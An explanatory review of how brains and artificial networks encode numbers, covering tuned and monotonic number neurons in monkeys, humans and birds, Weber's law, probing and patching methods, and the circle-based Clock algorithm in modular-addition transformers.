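# Circular, helical and logarithmic number codes in brains and neural networks

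## Four ways to code a number, and the tools that look for them

A number code is the rule by which a brain or an artificial neural network turns a quantity into a pattern of activity. In monkeys, crows and people, for example, some neurons each respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Small artificial networks that learn modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2) represent numbers as points on circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text, represent numbers on a helix, the curve of a corkscrew.

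Researchers infer a number code from measurements of activity, and one measurement can fit several codes. For example, numbers on a helix line up in order when viewed from the side, just as numbers on a straight line do.

### Activity as a point in space

Suppose an experimenter records the firing rates of 100 neurons while a monkey looks at seven dots. Those 100 numbers form an activation, the vector of outputs that a group of neurons, or a layer of an artificial network, produces for one input. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats such a vector as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, so the response to seven dots is a point in a 100-dimensional space.

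Eight dots give another point, usually nearby. A code is the rule that sends each number to its point, and the shape of the code is the figure all the points make. The individual axes need not mean anything. Rotating the whole figure can change every neuron's responses while leaving the distance between any two numbers the same.

### 7, 8 and 17 in each code

The table gives the formula for each of the four codes and the distances between three numbers under each. In a real activation, each code's shape would be tilted and stretched within the larger space and mixed with whatever else the activity encodes.

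| Code | Position of the number n | 7 to 8 | 7 to 17 | 8 to 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | n | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Logarithmic | ln n | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Circular, T = 10 | (cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T) | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Helical, T = 10, c = 0.05 | (cn, cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Distances compare within a row only, since each code has its own scale.

The magnitude code is the number line of the schoolroom. Every step of one covers the same distance, wherever on the line it falls.

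In a logarithmic code, the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio rather than their difference. The step from 7 to 8 is as long as the step from 70 to 80, and more than twice as long as the step from 17 to 18. Consecutive numbers get closer together as they grow, which fits Weber's law, the finding that people and animals tell two quantities apart by their ratio. The scale cannot include zero, because ln 0 is undefined.

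In a circular code, positions repeat after a period T. With T = 10, each increase of 1 turns the point by 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Counting from 7 to 17 takes one full turn, so both numbers share the same point. The code keeps only the residue mod 10, the remainder after division by ten, which is the units digit. On this circle, 9 is next to 0, and the number farthest from 7 is 2. A code with T = 2 separates odd from even numbers, and one with T = 7 suits the days of the week.

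A helix adds a linear term to the circle, which separates 17 from 7 by a distance that depends on the term's weight, c. At c = 0.05, as in the table, 17 is half a unit above 7 and closer to it than 8 is. Once c exceeds about 0.062, 8 is closer. "Helix" therefore refers to a family of codes, some of which group numbers mainly by units digit and others mainly by size. The family also includes curves with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one linear term together with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 7 and 17 coincide on the first three circles, so only the linear term and the period-100 circle separate them.

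The word "linear" causes some confusion here because a circle is curved but lies in a flat plane, and each of its two coordinates is a linear projection of the activation. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls such features linear because they occupy a small flat subspace, and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

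### One direction or many tuned units

The formulas don't specify how the code is distributed across neurons or units. In the simplest arrangement, a single magnitude direction in activation space encodes the number, and position along it increases with the number. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, recorded neurons in a parietal region of the monkey brain whose activity varied in a graded way with numerosity (the number of items in a set, perceived without using symbols to count) from 2 to 32. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, model such a neuron's response as a log n + b, with noise added. The response increases with the number in some neurons and decreases in others. Since every modeled response is linear in log n, the noise-free activations lie on one straight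 line however many neurons there are.

The alternative is a population of tuned units. A tuning curve plots a neuron's average response against the quantity shown. A tuned neuron's curve has a peak, so the neuron might fire most for four items and less for three or five. The review *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* reports such neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, the frontal and parietal cortex of monkeys, and a region of the bird brain. As the number grows, activity passes from one group of units to the next, and the point moves along a curved path through many dimensions.

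How sharply it bends depends on the width of the tuning curves. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows this for the orientation of an edge. With narrow tuning, two orientations 30 degrees apart can drive entirely different neurons, and are then as distant as two orientations 90 degrees apart. Wide tuning makes the responses overlap, so small differences in orientation give small distances. The same holds for number. If the tuning curves are evenly spaced bell curves with a standard deviation of one item, the points for 7 and 8 lie at 47 per cent of the greatest possible distance, while 17 is practically at the maximum from both. No single unit's output grows steadily with the number in this population, but the sum of all the outputs, each weighted by its unit's preferred number, does so away from the ends of the range. Magnitude can therefore be read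 from a tuned population along one direction.

The two arrangements are hard to tell apart in real recordings. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neuron that prefers the largest number shown looks just like one whose response keeps rising. Noise can also make rising and falling neurons look as if they have peaks. Chen and Verguts simulated two brain areas, each with 50 rising and 50 falling neurons and none with a peak, and showed them the numbers 1 to 5. They then sorted the neurons by strongest response, as an earlier study of monkeys without number training had done. The sorted groups had bell-shaped average tuning curves because noise had pushed some neurons into the groups "preferring" 2, 3 or 4, and the noisier area had more of these neurons. Sorting by strongest response therefore cannot show whether neurons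 have peaks, though the simulation does not prove that the monkeys' neurons were monotonic.

The shape of the points doesn't identify the tuning curves either. Two neurons with wave-shaped tuning, a quarter-cycle apart, trace a perfect circle, and so does a large population of neurons with wave-shaped tuning and evenly spread preferences. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the general point that tuning curves determine the geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves produce the same geometry.

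### What can be read out

A linear probe is a regression that predicts the number from the activation h. Its estimate is w · h + b, where the weights w and the constant b are chosen to minimize the squared errors. The usual score is R², the share of the number's variance that the fit explains. An R² of 1 means the probe recovers every number exactly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average each time. For categories, such as digits, a linear classifier replaces the regression.

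A high R² on numbers left out of the fit shows that the quantity is decodable, meaning that an outside observer with access to the activation could read it off. In the three language models that Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, an activation has 4,096 coordinates. With that many weights and only a hundred numbers to predict, a regression can generally match its training data whatever the code, so the test must use new numbers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews other checks, such as training the same probe on shuffled labels or on a network with random weights. Random networks support a good deal of decoding.

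Even a probe that passes these checks may be decoding a related variable instead of the one it was trained to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from grammar, in which a probe for a word's grammatical category may be detecting which word it is. Such related variables are common in arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, as Kumar and colleagues note, the product of the units digits, 21, determines the final 1, so a probe for the answer's last digit can succeed by decoding the 21.

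### What shape the points make

Principal component analysis (PCA) works without labels. It finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. A plot of the first few components often shows a line or a ring. The result depends on which numbers are included. For the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a first component that rises roughly linearly. When they included numbers up to 360, the first component broke sharply at 100. Because PCA ranks directions by spread alone, a ring may not appear in the first two components. In GPT-2, a small and older model, Engels and colleagues found a ring of weekdays on the second and third components of a cluster of features. The first component reflected how strongly those features were active.

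The Fourier transform is a more sensitive tool for finding periodic codes. Here it is applied over numbers instead of time. It takes one unit's outputs for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and splits that series into waves of different periods. The Fourier spectrum plots the strength of each wave, and a cosine and sine pair at one period is called a Fourier feature. A peak at period T = 10 means that outputs tend to repeat every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged the spectra of GPT-J's units and found peaks at 2, 5 and 10. They were rightly more cautious about long periods, since outputs that rise steadily with the number also produce strength at the long end of the spectrum. They kept T = 100 because of its magnitude and because people write numbers in base 10.

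A similarity matrix, or more exactly a dissimilarity matrix, lists the distance between every pair of points. The table above gives three entries from each of four such matrices. In the full matrix for a magnitude code, distances grow steadily away from the diagonal, while for a circle with T = 10 they fall back to zero at every tenth step. Because rotating the points leaves the matrix unchanged, Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend it for comparing a brain with a computer model, where no one knows which neuron should correspond to which unit. They also distinguish it from decoding, because a classifier can tell two groups of points apart under many different arrangements, and the matrix shows which arrangement the points have.

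### What the system uses

Probes, PCA, spectra and matrices all describe unaltered activity. Testing whether the rest of the network depends on a pattern requires changing that pattern. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes how activation patching does this in three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on 7 + 5 and stores the activation at the 7, then runs it on 8 + 5 for comparison. The third run repeats 8 + 5 with the stored activation in place of the one at the 8, and the experimenter checks whether the output moves from 13 towards 12.

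This locates the information but doesn't show what form it takes. To test for a particular code, researchers insert a fitted version of it into the network. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They replaced the weekday's activation with the point where an ideal circle would put a different day, and set everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation.

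Ablation removes part of a network's activity and measures how much performance drops. The experimenter replaces an activation with zeros or, better, with its average, sometimes only in the few dimensions that hold the suspected circle or line. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of result. Restoring a behaviour by patching shows that the inserted activation was sufficient for it, while breaking a behaviour shows that the original activation was necessary. Neither implies the other, because networks have redundant components. In some models a backup component takes over when the main one fails, and in one study it made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a code is unused. Any result also holds only for the kind of prompt tested.

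A concept can be decodable from a network's activity without that activity having a clear shape, and even a clear shape may not be used in the network's calculations. GPT-2 has a ring of weekdays, yet it got 8 of 49 of Engels and colleagues' weekday sums right, about what guessing would give, so the ring does not do this arithmetic. Kumar and colleagues tested for such gaps in addition and multiplication problems, using three open models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. They analysed combinations of model, task, layer, arithmetic concept and preprocessing. Without preprocessing, 89 per cent of 1,620 combinations were decodable. They then looked for a clearly identified shape, evidence that it belonged to the concept in question and not to a related one, and an effect on the output. Of the 1,330 combinations for which they could judge whether the shape belonged to the concept, 46 met every criterion.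 They consider that count conservative, since missing any one threshold excludes a combination, and they read the activations only at the equals sign. The gap between the two figures is still large enough to raise the question, for every claim about number codes, of whether a system with activity shaped like a number line represents number that way.

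## Number neurons tuned on a compressed scale

Number neurons have tuning curves that each peak at a preferred number of items. Andreas Nieder, a neurobiologist at the University of Tübingen, and his colleagues have recorded these neurons in monkeys since 2002, and later in crows and people. The curves look symmetrical and about equally wide when plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so Nieder's group concludes that the brain represents number on a compressed scale. The conclusion depends on the assumptions that the neurons really have peaks and that the axis on which their curves look regular is also the scale on which the brain places numbers.

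### Two explanations of Weber's law

By Weber's law, the smallest difference an observer can detect is a constant fraction of the magnitude, so telling 20 dots from 16 at a glance is about as hard as telling 10 from 8. For numbers, the law appears as a distance effect (observers make fewer errors as two numbers move apart) and a size effect (at the same distance, larger numbers are harder to tell apart).

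A logarithmic scale explains Weber's law. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. If the brain places the number n at ln n, with the same amount of noise everywhere, then 8 and 10 are as far apart as 16 and 20, and an observer confuses the two pairs equally often. In the rival explanation, the brain spaces numbers evenly, placing n at n on average, but the position varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation proportional to n. Psychologists call this scalar variability.

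A logarithmic scale with constant noise and a linear scale with noise proportional to the number make almost the same predictions. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on the logarithmic scale and 0.15n on the linear one. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between two average positions divided by the standard deviation of the noise. On the logarithmic scale, 8 and 10 are 0.223 apart, so d′ is 0.223/0.15, or 1.49. On the linear scale they are 2 apart, and their standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.5, with a root mean square of 1.36, so d′ is 1.47. For 16 and 20, d′ is unchanged on both scales, because the logarithmic distance stays the same and the linear distance and standard deviations all double. An observer picking the larger set would be right about 85 per cent of the time on either account.

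In theory, larger ratios distinguish the logarithmic and linear accounts. For 8 against 16, d′ is 4.6 on the logarithmic scale and 4.2 on the linear one. But at this ratio both accounts predict fewer than two errors in a thousand trials, so a few lapses of attention would hide the difference.

Behaviour can still rule out other kinds of noise. If the noise on a linear scale were constant, 16 against 20 would have twice the d′ of 8 against 10. If each item added its own independent error, the standard deviation would grow with the square root of the number, and d′ would be 1.4 times as large for the bigger pair. Scott, Constantinople and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*. Seven rats watched up to 15 flashes on each side and got water for going to the side with more. They chose correctly in 70 per cent of about 525,000 trials. The researchers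 fitted these choices with a model that left open how fast the noise grows. The fit was best when the standard deviation rose in proportion to the number of flashes, and worse when it rose with the square root. This favours scalar variability over independent errors, but it doesn't count against a logarithmic scale with constant noise, because the noise in the model was defined on a linear scale.

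### Recordings during a matching task

Behaviour also results from many stages of processing. Nieder and Miller (2003) point out in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude* that several stages with different scales could together produce behaviour that follows Weber's law. They therefore looked for the scale in single neurons.

The experimenters trained two rhesus monkeys on a delayed match-to-numerosity task. The monkey holds a lever and looks at a central point. A sample display of dots appears for 800 milliseconds, followed by a one-second delay and then a test display. If the test has as many dots as the sample, the monkey releases the lever and gets juice. If it doesn't, the monkey keeps holding until a second test display appears, which always matches. The dots changed size and position from trial to trial, and no sample was identical to its test. In control displays, the experimenters also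 equalized the total area or circumference of the dots, or varied how densely they were packed. The monkeys still performed well, so they were probably judging number and not the amount of black on the screen.

Nieder and Miller recorded 352 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The number of dots affected the firing of 131 neurons while the sample was visible and 111 during the delay. Each of these neurons responded most to one of the numbers from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the response curves of all neurons with the same preferred number. The averaged curves were bell-shaped, and they were wider for larger preferred numbers. On a linear axis they were lopsided, with a gentler slope towards larger numbers.

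To compare scales, they plotted the same tuning curves on four axes: n, n to the power 0.5, n to the power 0.33, and log n. The power functions come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who argued that sensation follows a power of the stimulus rather than its logarithm. On each axis they fitted a Gaussian, a symmetrical bell curve, to the tuning curves, so a higher R² means a more symmetrical tuning curve. They did the same with the monkeys' performance curves, which show how often a monkey accepted each test number as a match for a given sample.

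| Data | Linear | Power 0.5 | Power 0.33 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Neurons, sample period | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Neurons, delay period | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

All three compressed scales fit significantly better than the linear one. The differences in fit are small because a slightly lopsided curve still resembles a Gaussian. The widths of the curves also support compression, since they stayed nearly constant across preferred numbers on the logarithmic axis. The curves were no more compressed during the delay than while the dots were on the screen. Nieder and Miller take this as evidence against a model in which memory is the main source of imprecision.

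Testing only five numbers limits the comparison of scales, and a neuron that prefers 1 or 5 shows only one side of its tuning curve. Nieder and Merten (2007), in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*, extended the range to 30 dots. They used sixteen sample numbers, and the nonmatching test displays had about 30 or 60 per cent more or fewer dots than the sample. Of 519 prefrontal neurons, 150 were selective for number during the sample and 138 during the delay, and every number shown had some neurons that preferred it. On a linear axis, the standard deviation of the tuning curves grew by 0.38 for each increase of one in the preferred number. On a logarithmic axis, it hardly changed. The fits of the three compressed scales did not differ significantly, so the recordings are better evidence for compression than for a logarithm in particular.

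Nieder and Merten also compared the neurons' precision with the monkeys'. They calculated a Weber fraction for each curve by dividing its width at half height by the number at its lower edge. The average was 0.42 for the monkeys' performance and 1.20 for the neurons. On an axis of natural logarithms, these correspond to bell curves with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.33, so the noise in the worked example above is about the width of a monkey's performance curve. Nieder and Merten suggest that the monkeys were more precise because behaviour relies on the most sensitive neurons, not on average ones. When a monkey made an error, neurons fired at only about 70 per cent of their usual rate for their preferred number. That links the neurons to the decision, although a correlation can't show that the monkeys' choices depended on them.

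If the standard deviation is 0.33 and the preferred numbers are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis, the points for 7 and 8 are separated by 20 per cent of the greatest possible distance, and those for 17 and 18 by 9 per cent. A tuned population traces a curved path, so logarithmic compression here refers to spacing along that path. Even spacing on the logarithmic axis also means that more neurons prefer small numbers. Consistent with this, Nieder and Merten found that 1 was the most common preferred number.

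### What tuning curves say about the scale

Nieder and Miller use the symmetry of neurons' tuning curves to test the linear account, which behaviour alone couldn't do. In their version of this account, each number has a symmetrical bell curve on a linear axis, with a width proportional to the number. They reject it because the recorded curves are skewed towards larger numbers.

However, a linear scale can also produce lopsided tuning curves if noise grows with the number of dots. Suppose a neuron fires only when a noisy linear estimate lands on 20, and the estimate's standard deviation is again 0.15 times the number of dots. For 25 dots the standard deviation is 3.75, so the estimate lands on 20 fairly often. For 15 dots it is only 2.25, so an error of the same size is much rarer. The neuron's average response to 25 dots is 33 per cent of its response to 20, and its response to 15 is 11 per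 cent, so its tuning curve is lopsided in the same direction as the recorded ones.

The neuron's tuning curve is also nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic axis. On this axis, 16 and 25 are equally far from 20, because 20/16 equals 25/20. The neuron's response to 16 is 31 per cent, while a logarithmic scale with constant noise would give 33 per cent for both numbers. The recordings are too variable to reliably show a difference of two percentage points.

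The tuning data therefore rule out a linear scale with symmetrical tuning curves, but they don't distinguish a logarithmic scale from a linear one whose noise grows with number. To do so, an experimenter would need to know how much of a curve's width comes from estimates that vary between trials, and how much from the neuron's response to any given estimate. Averages over trials combine the two. Recording many neurons at once might separate them, because a misjudged display should shift the whole population's activity on that trial.

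### Human neurons, numerals and zero

Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobe of nine people with severe epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients did simple sums with numbers from 1 to 5, shown either as dots or as Arabic numerals. For dots, 16 per cent of the neurons were selective, and their firing dropped gradually with distance from the preferred number. Only 3 per cent were selective for numerals, and their firing dropped abruptly, with hardly any distance effect. Just six neurons responded selectively to both formats.

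A classifier trained on the selective neurons identified the number of dots in 66 per cent of trials and the numeral in 39 per cent, where chance was 20 per cent. Its wrong answers for dots were mostly close to the correct number, while those for numerals were spread almost evenly. The evidence for a compressed scale therefore applies mainly to perceived numerosity, and the brain may represent the symbol 5 differently. This contrast is still tentative because so few neurons were selective for numerals.

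Training can link numerals to dot quantities. Diester and Nieder (2007, *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*) spent months teaching two monkeys to match the numerals 1 to 4 with the matching numbers of dots. Afterwards, 157 of 692 prefrontal neurons had similar tuning curves for dots and numerals, with a distance effect in both formats. Only 8 of 437 parietal neurons had such tuning.

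Human recordings also complicate the logarithmic account for the smallest numbers. In *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers* (2023), Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues asked 17 patients to judge whether a display of 0 to 9 dots was odd or even. Of 801 neurons, 121 were selective for number. Their tuning curves were equally narrow for preferred numbers from 0 to 3 and grew steadily wider from about 4 or 5 up. If the scale were logarithmic with constant noise, the curve for 3 should be three times as wide as the curve for 1. Only the number neurons that preferred 0 to 3 fired below their resting rate for other numbers.

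The change in width coincides with the limit of subitizing, people's ability to recognize up to about four items quickly and almost without error. Kutter and colleagues conclude that the brain has separate mechanisms for small and large numbers. Nieder and Merten found no such change in monkeys, whose performance curves were equally wide for small and large numbers on a logarithmic axis. The studies differ in species, brain region, training and task, any of which might explain the disagreement.

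Zero is a further problem for a logarithmic scale because its logarithm is undefined. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, report human neurons that signal zero, both as an empty display and as a numeral. The researchers place zero on the same number line as the other numbers, although the neurons encode an empty display distinctly from other small sets. Both a power function and the logarithm of n + 1 can include zero.

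### Neurons that rise or fall throughout

The evidence so far has come from neurons with peaks. Roitman and colleagues instead recorded graded responses, an example of summation coding. Their monkeys only had to look at a target. Beforehand, a display of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots indicated how much juice they would get, but they received it whether or not they attended to the dots. Of 57 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, 31 had responses that changed monotonically with number, rising in 14 and falling in 17.

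Linear and logarithmic scales fit these neurons about equally well. In neurons whose firing rose with number, the average correlation was 0.86 with the number and 0.82 with its logarithm. In neurons whose firing fell, the correlations were −0.73 and −0.82, which slightly favors the logarithm. A close result was likely because the five numbers shown correlate at 0.93 with their logarithms.

Tuned and monotonic neurons might belong to successive stages. In several models, summation units first add up the items, and number neurons then respond to the total. Nieder and Merten doubt that prefrontal neurons work this way. If the neurons preferring 1 were monotonic inputs to the others, many of them should have gentle slopes, but their average Weber fraction was 0.80, sharper than the overall mean of about 1.2. The neurons preferring 30 were also sharper than average, at 1.04. This is reasonable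 evidence about prefrontal cortex, but summation could still happen elsewhere, for example in the parietal neurons that Roitman and colleagues recorded.

Neurons that prefer the smallest or largest number tested may be tuned to that number, or their responses may simply fall or rise with number. Diester and Nieder, for example, describe a neuron with a preferred number of 4 whose response rises from 1 to 4, the largest number they showed. Chen and Verguts extended this doubt to neurons that prefer numbers in the middle of the range, because noise made rising and falling neurons in their simulation seem to peak there. They were reinterpreting recordings that Viswanathan and Nieder had published in 2013 from monkeys without number training.

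As in those recordings, more neurons in the simulated parietal area also preferred 4 than 3, and more preferred 3 than 2. Chen and Verguts took the slopes of their simulated neurons from a fit to Roitman and colleagues' data. With those slopes (and natural logarithms), a rising neuron's average responses to 4 and 5 differ by 2.0, which is half the standard deviation of the noise in the simulated parietal area, so noise often makes the response to 4 the strongest. A falling neuron's average responses to 1 and 2 differ by 3.7, so fewer falling neurons are misclassified.

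Monotonic neurons, whose firing only rises or only falls as number increases, might also explain the results from trained monkeys. Nieder and Merten compared each neuron's preferred number in the two halves of its trials and found an average correlation of 0.80 for the sample period. Monotonic neurons would also give a high correlation, since rising neurons would prefer large numbers in both halves and falling neurons small ones. The overall distribution of preferred numbers doesn't rule them out either. Neurons preferring 1 were the most common, and during the sample period there was a slight surplus at 26, 28 and 30, much as one would expect from a mixture of falling and rising neurons. Individual cells are more convincing evidence of tuning, such as one that fired most for 20 dots, well inside the range. Chen and Verguts simulated only the numbers 1 to 5, so their result is a more serious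 problem for the findings from untrained monkeys than for these.

The closest thing to a reply from Nieder's group is a review, *Magnitude Codes for Cross-Modal Working Memory in the Primate Frontal Association Cortex* (Nieder, 2017). It presents the 2013 recordings as evidence that tuned neurons exist without training, and doesn't cite the simulation. Nieder proposes reconciling the two codes by suggesting that the task determines which one appears. Prefrontal neurons respond monotonically to vibration frequency when monkeys have to judge which of two vibrations is faster. Matching requires an absolute value, such as exactly three, and Nieder thinks this favours neurons that respond most to one value. He predicts that monkeys trained to say which display has more dots would show summation coding, but notes that nobody had yet tested this using both tasks with the same kind of magnitude.

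Recent results from pigeons fit this explanation poorly. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) reports recordings from 467 neurons in a visual area of the bird forebrain. The birds had to discriminate the number of items in a sample display, a task closer to Nieder's than to Roitman and colleagues'. All 191 number-selective neurons responded roughly monotonically, with firing rising with number in 155 and falling in 36. Because this is a visual area, these neurons might still be an early stage that provides input to tuned neurons elsewhere in the brain.

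Artificial vision networks also tend to use summation, the simpler code. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* describes a network in which 23 units responded to the number of items, and not to their total area, before training. After the network was trained on images without number labels, 62 units did so. Their responses rose or fell with number, without peaking at a particular number. Some sensitivity to number can evidently arise without training on number, but this doesn't explain how tuned neurons develop.

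Chen and Verguts's objection to sorting units by their strongest response applies to claims that untrained networks also contain peaked number units. A better test would be to assign each unit's preferred number using one set of images, then check for the peak in another set with different dot sizes and layouts.

### Why compression might be useful

In the senses, compression usually begins in the receptors. Compression of number can't begin there, because no receptor responds to "two" whatever the items are. Nieder and Miller suggest that compression may still have the same benefit, which is to let a neuron with a limited range of firing rates cover a wider range of magnitudes.

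The theory of efficient coding assumes that a brain has limited capacity and should give most of it to the values that occur most often. If the noise is the same all along an internal scale, the scale carries the most information when stretches of equal length are used equally often. The slope of the scale at each number should then be proportional to how often that number occurs. If the frequency of n falls as 1/n, integrating the slope gives ln n, a logarithmic scale.

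The best scale depends on how often each number occurs. If the frequency falls as 1/√n, the best scale is a power function with an exponent of 0.5, and if all numbers are equally common, it is linear. Efficient coding is therefore compatible with every scale Nieder and Miller compared, and testing it would require measuring how often animals encounter different numbers. The experiments can't have produced the compression this way, because the researchers balanced the numbers across trials, so any adaptation must have happened earlier in the monkeys' lives or in evolution. Researchers have also reported compression in language models, including logarithmic spacing of numbers and features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track a character count and respond to a wider range of counts as the count grows.

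### The number of movements a monkey plans

In the matching task a monkey perceives a number and remembers it. Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, asked whether neurons also represent a number that the animal is about to produce. Two monkeys saw a number from 1 to 5, shown as dots or a numeral. After a one-second planning period, they had to release a handle that many times and then look at a confirmation mark to show that they had finished. They had to wait for a signal before each movement, and the intervals between signals varied, so they couldn't rely on timing. The monkeys produced the right number in 61 and 56 per cent of trials, against a chance level of 12.5 per cent. Most errors were off by one, and errors spread more widely for larger numbers, as they do in perception.

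The researchers recorded 247 neurons in the ventral intraparietal area. Of these, 21 were selective for number alone while the cue was visible, and 85 were during planning. These neurons fired less the further the number of movements was from their preferred number. Forty of the 85 preferred 1 and only five preferred 3, so the evidence for peaks is weakest in the middle of the range, where the simulation had raised doubts. However, preferred numbers were reliable across separate halves of the data.

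A classifier trained on the whole population's activity during planning identified the intended number in 66.5 per cent of trials, where chance was 20 per cent. When trained on dots and tested on numerals, it still reached 60 per cent, which suggests that the neurons represented the number rather than the cue's appearance. The decoded number also reflected errors in which the monkeys made too many or too few movements. Seidler and colleagues then trained a classifier on the selective neurons' activity during the cue. It was right in 47 per cent of trials when tested on the same period and in 32 per cent when tested on planning, where the threshold for significance was 26 per cent. The code for the number seen therefore carries over only partly to the number planned.

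## Modular addition networks and grid cells

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum, so a code whose positions repeat suits it well. Several research groups have trained small networks on this task and traced how they compute the answer. The groups agree that the networks place numbers on circles and depend on those circles, but disagree about the intermediate steps. In brains, neurons called grid cells also use a periodic code, but it represents an animal's location.

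### A transformer that adds on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, to compute a + b mod 113. Its input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of 128 values, called its embedding. An attention layer copies information from a and b to the equals sign, 512 neurons process the result, and a final matrix converts their outputs into 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

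At the start of training, the embedding of each number was random. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

By then the embedding table had placed the numbers on circles. On a circle of frequency k, the number n sits at (cos wn, sin wn), where w = 2πk/113. Counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times, so the period T is 113/k. A Fourier transform of the table showed six frequencies with appreciable strength, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

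The attention layer and the neurons then multiply the coordinates of a by those of b, and combine the products according to the school formulas for adding angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, the output matrix compares this new point with the position of every candidate answer c. At each frequency, c gets a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is the correct remainder. The network adds these scores across frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

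An example is 7 + 5 mod 10. On the circle with T = 10, 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their coordinates are (−0.31, −0.95) and (−1, 0), so the formulas give 0.31 for the cosine of the sum and 0.95 for the sine. That is the point at 72°, the position of 2. Adding the angles directly gives 432°, which is also 72° once a full turn is subtracted. The answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 score 0.81, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

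Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use a version of it for addition.

Multiplying two inputs is the hard step, because an ordinary layer computes weighted sums. Attention can multiply because it scales the content it copies by a weight that depends on the input. In two of the network's four attention heads, the weight on a was about 0.5 plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. The content these heads copied was mostly a circle of the same frequency, so the result contained products such as cos wa · cos wb. The other two heads together made the circles larger. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely fitted a formula built from sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency.

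These circles don't arrange numbers by size. At frequency 14 the period is about 8.07, so the nearest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105, while 7 and 8 are about 45 degrees apart. Modular addition doesn't require the usual order, because every correct sum stays correct if we multiply every number by 14 (mod 113).

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) count 12,656 relabelings that preserve addition mod 113. They trained transformers on two artificial languages with separate tokens for the same 113 numbers. When the networks learned only addition, their activations for the same answer in the two languages were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. When they also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, the similarity was 0.843, because any relabeling that changes a number breaks at least one of the two tasks. A circle learned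 from modular addition therefore encodes a place in a cycle and is poor evidence that the network represents magnitude.

### Why one circle is not enough

Because 113 is prime, any one of the circles gives all 113 numbers different positions, so one circle would be enough in principle. But the positions are very close together. At the lowest frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores cos(2π/113), a lead of only 0.0015.

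A higher frequency doesn't increase this lead, because it only reorders the same 113 points on the circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.71, but an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113.

Adding frequencies helps because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency can score much lower at another. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five of the network's frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score 2.59. The right answer's lead is therefore 2.41, more than 1,500 times as large as with one circle.

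The size of the lead matters because the network converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them. For the right answer to be 100 times as probable as its closest rival, its score must be 4.6 higher. To reach that lead, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 with one circle, but only by about 1.9 with these five. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, therefore discourages the one-circle solution.

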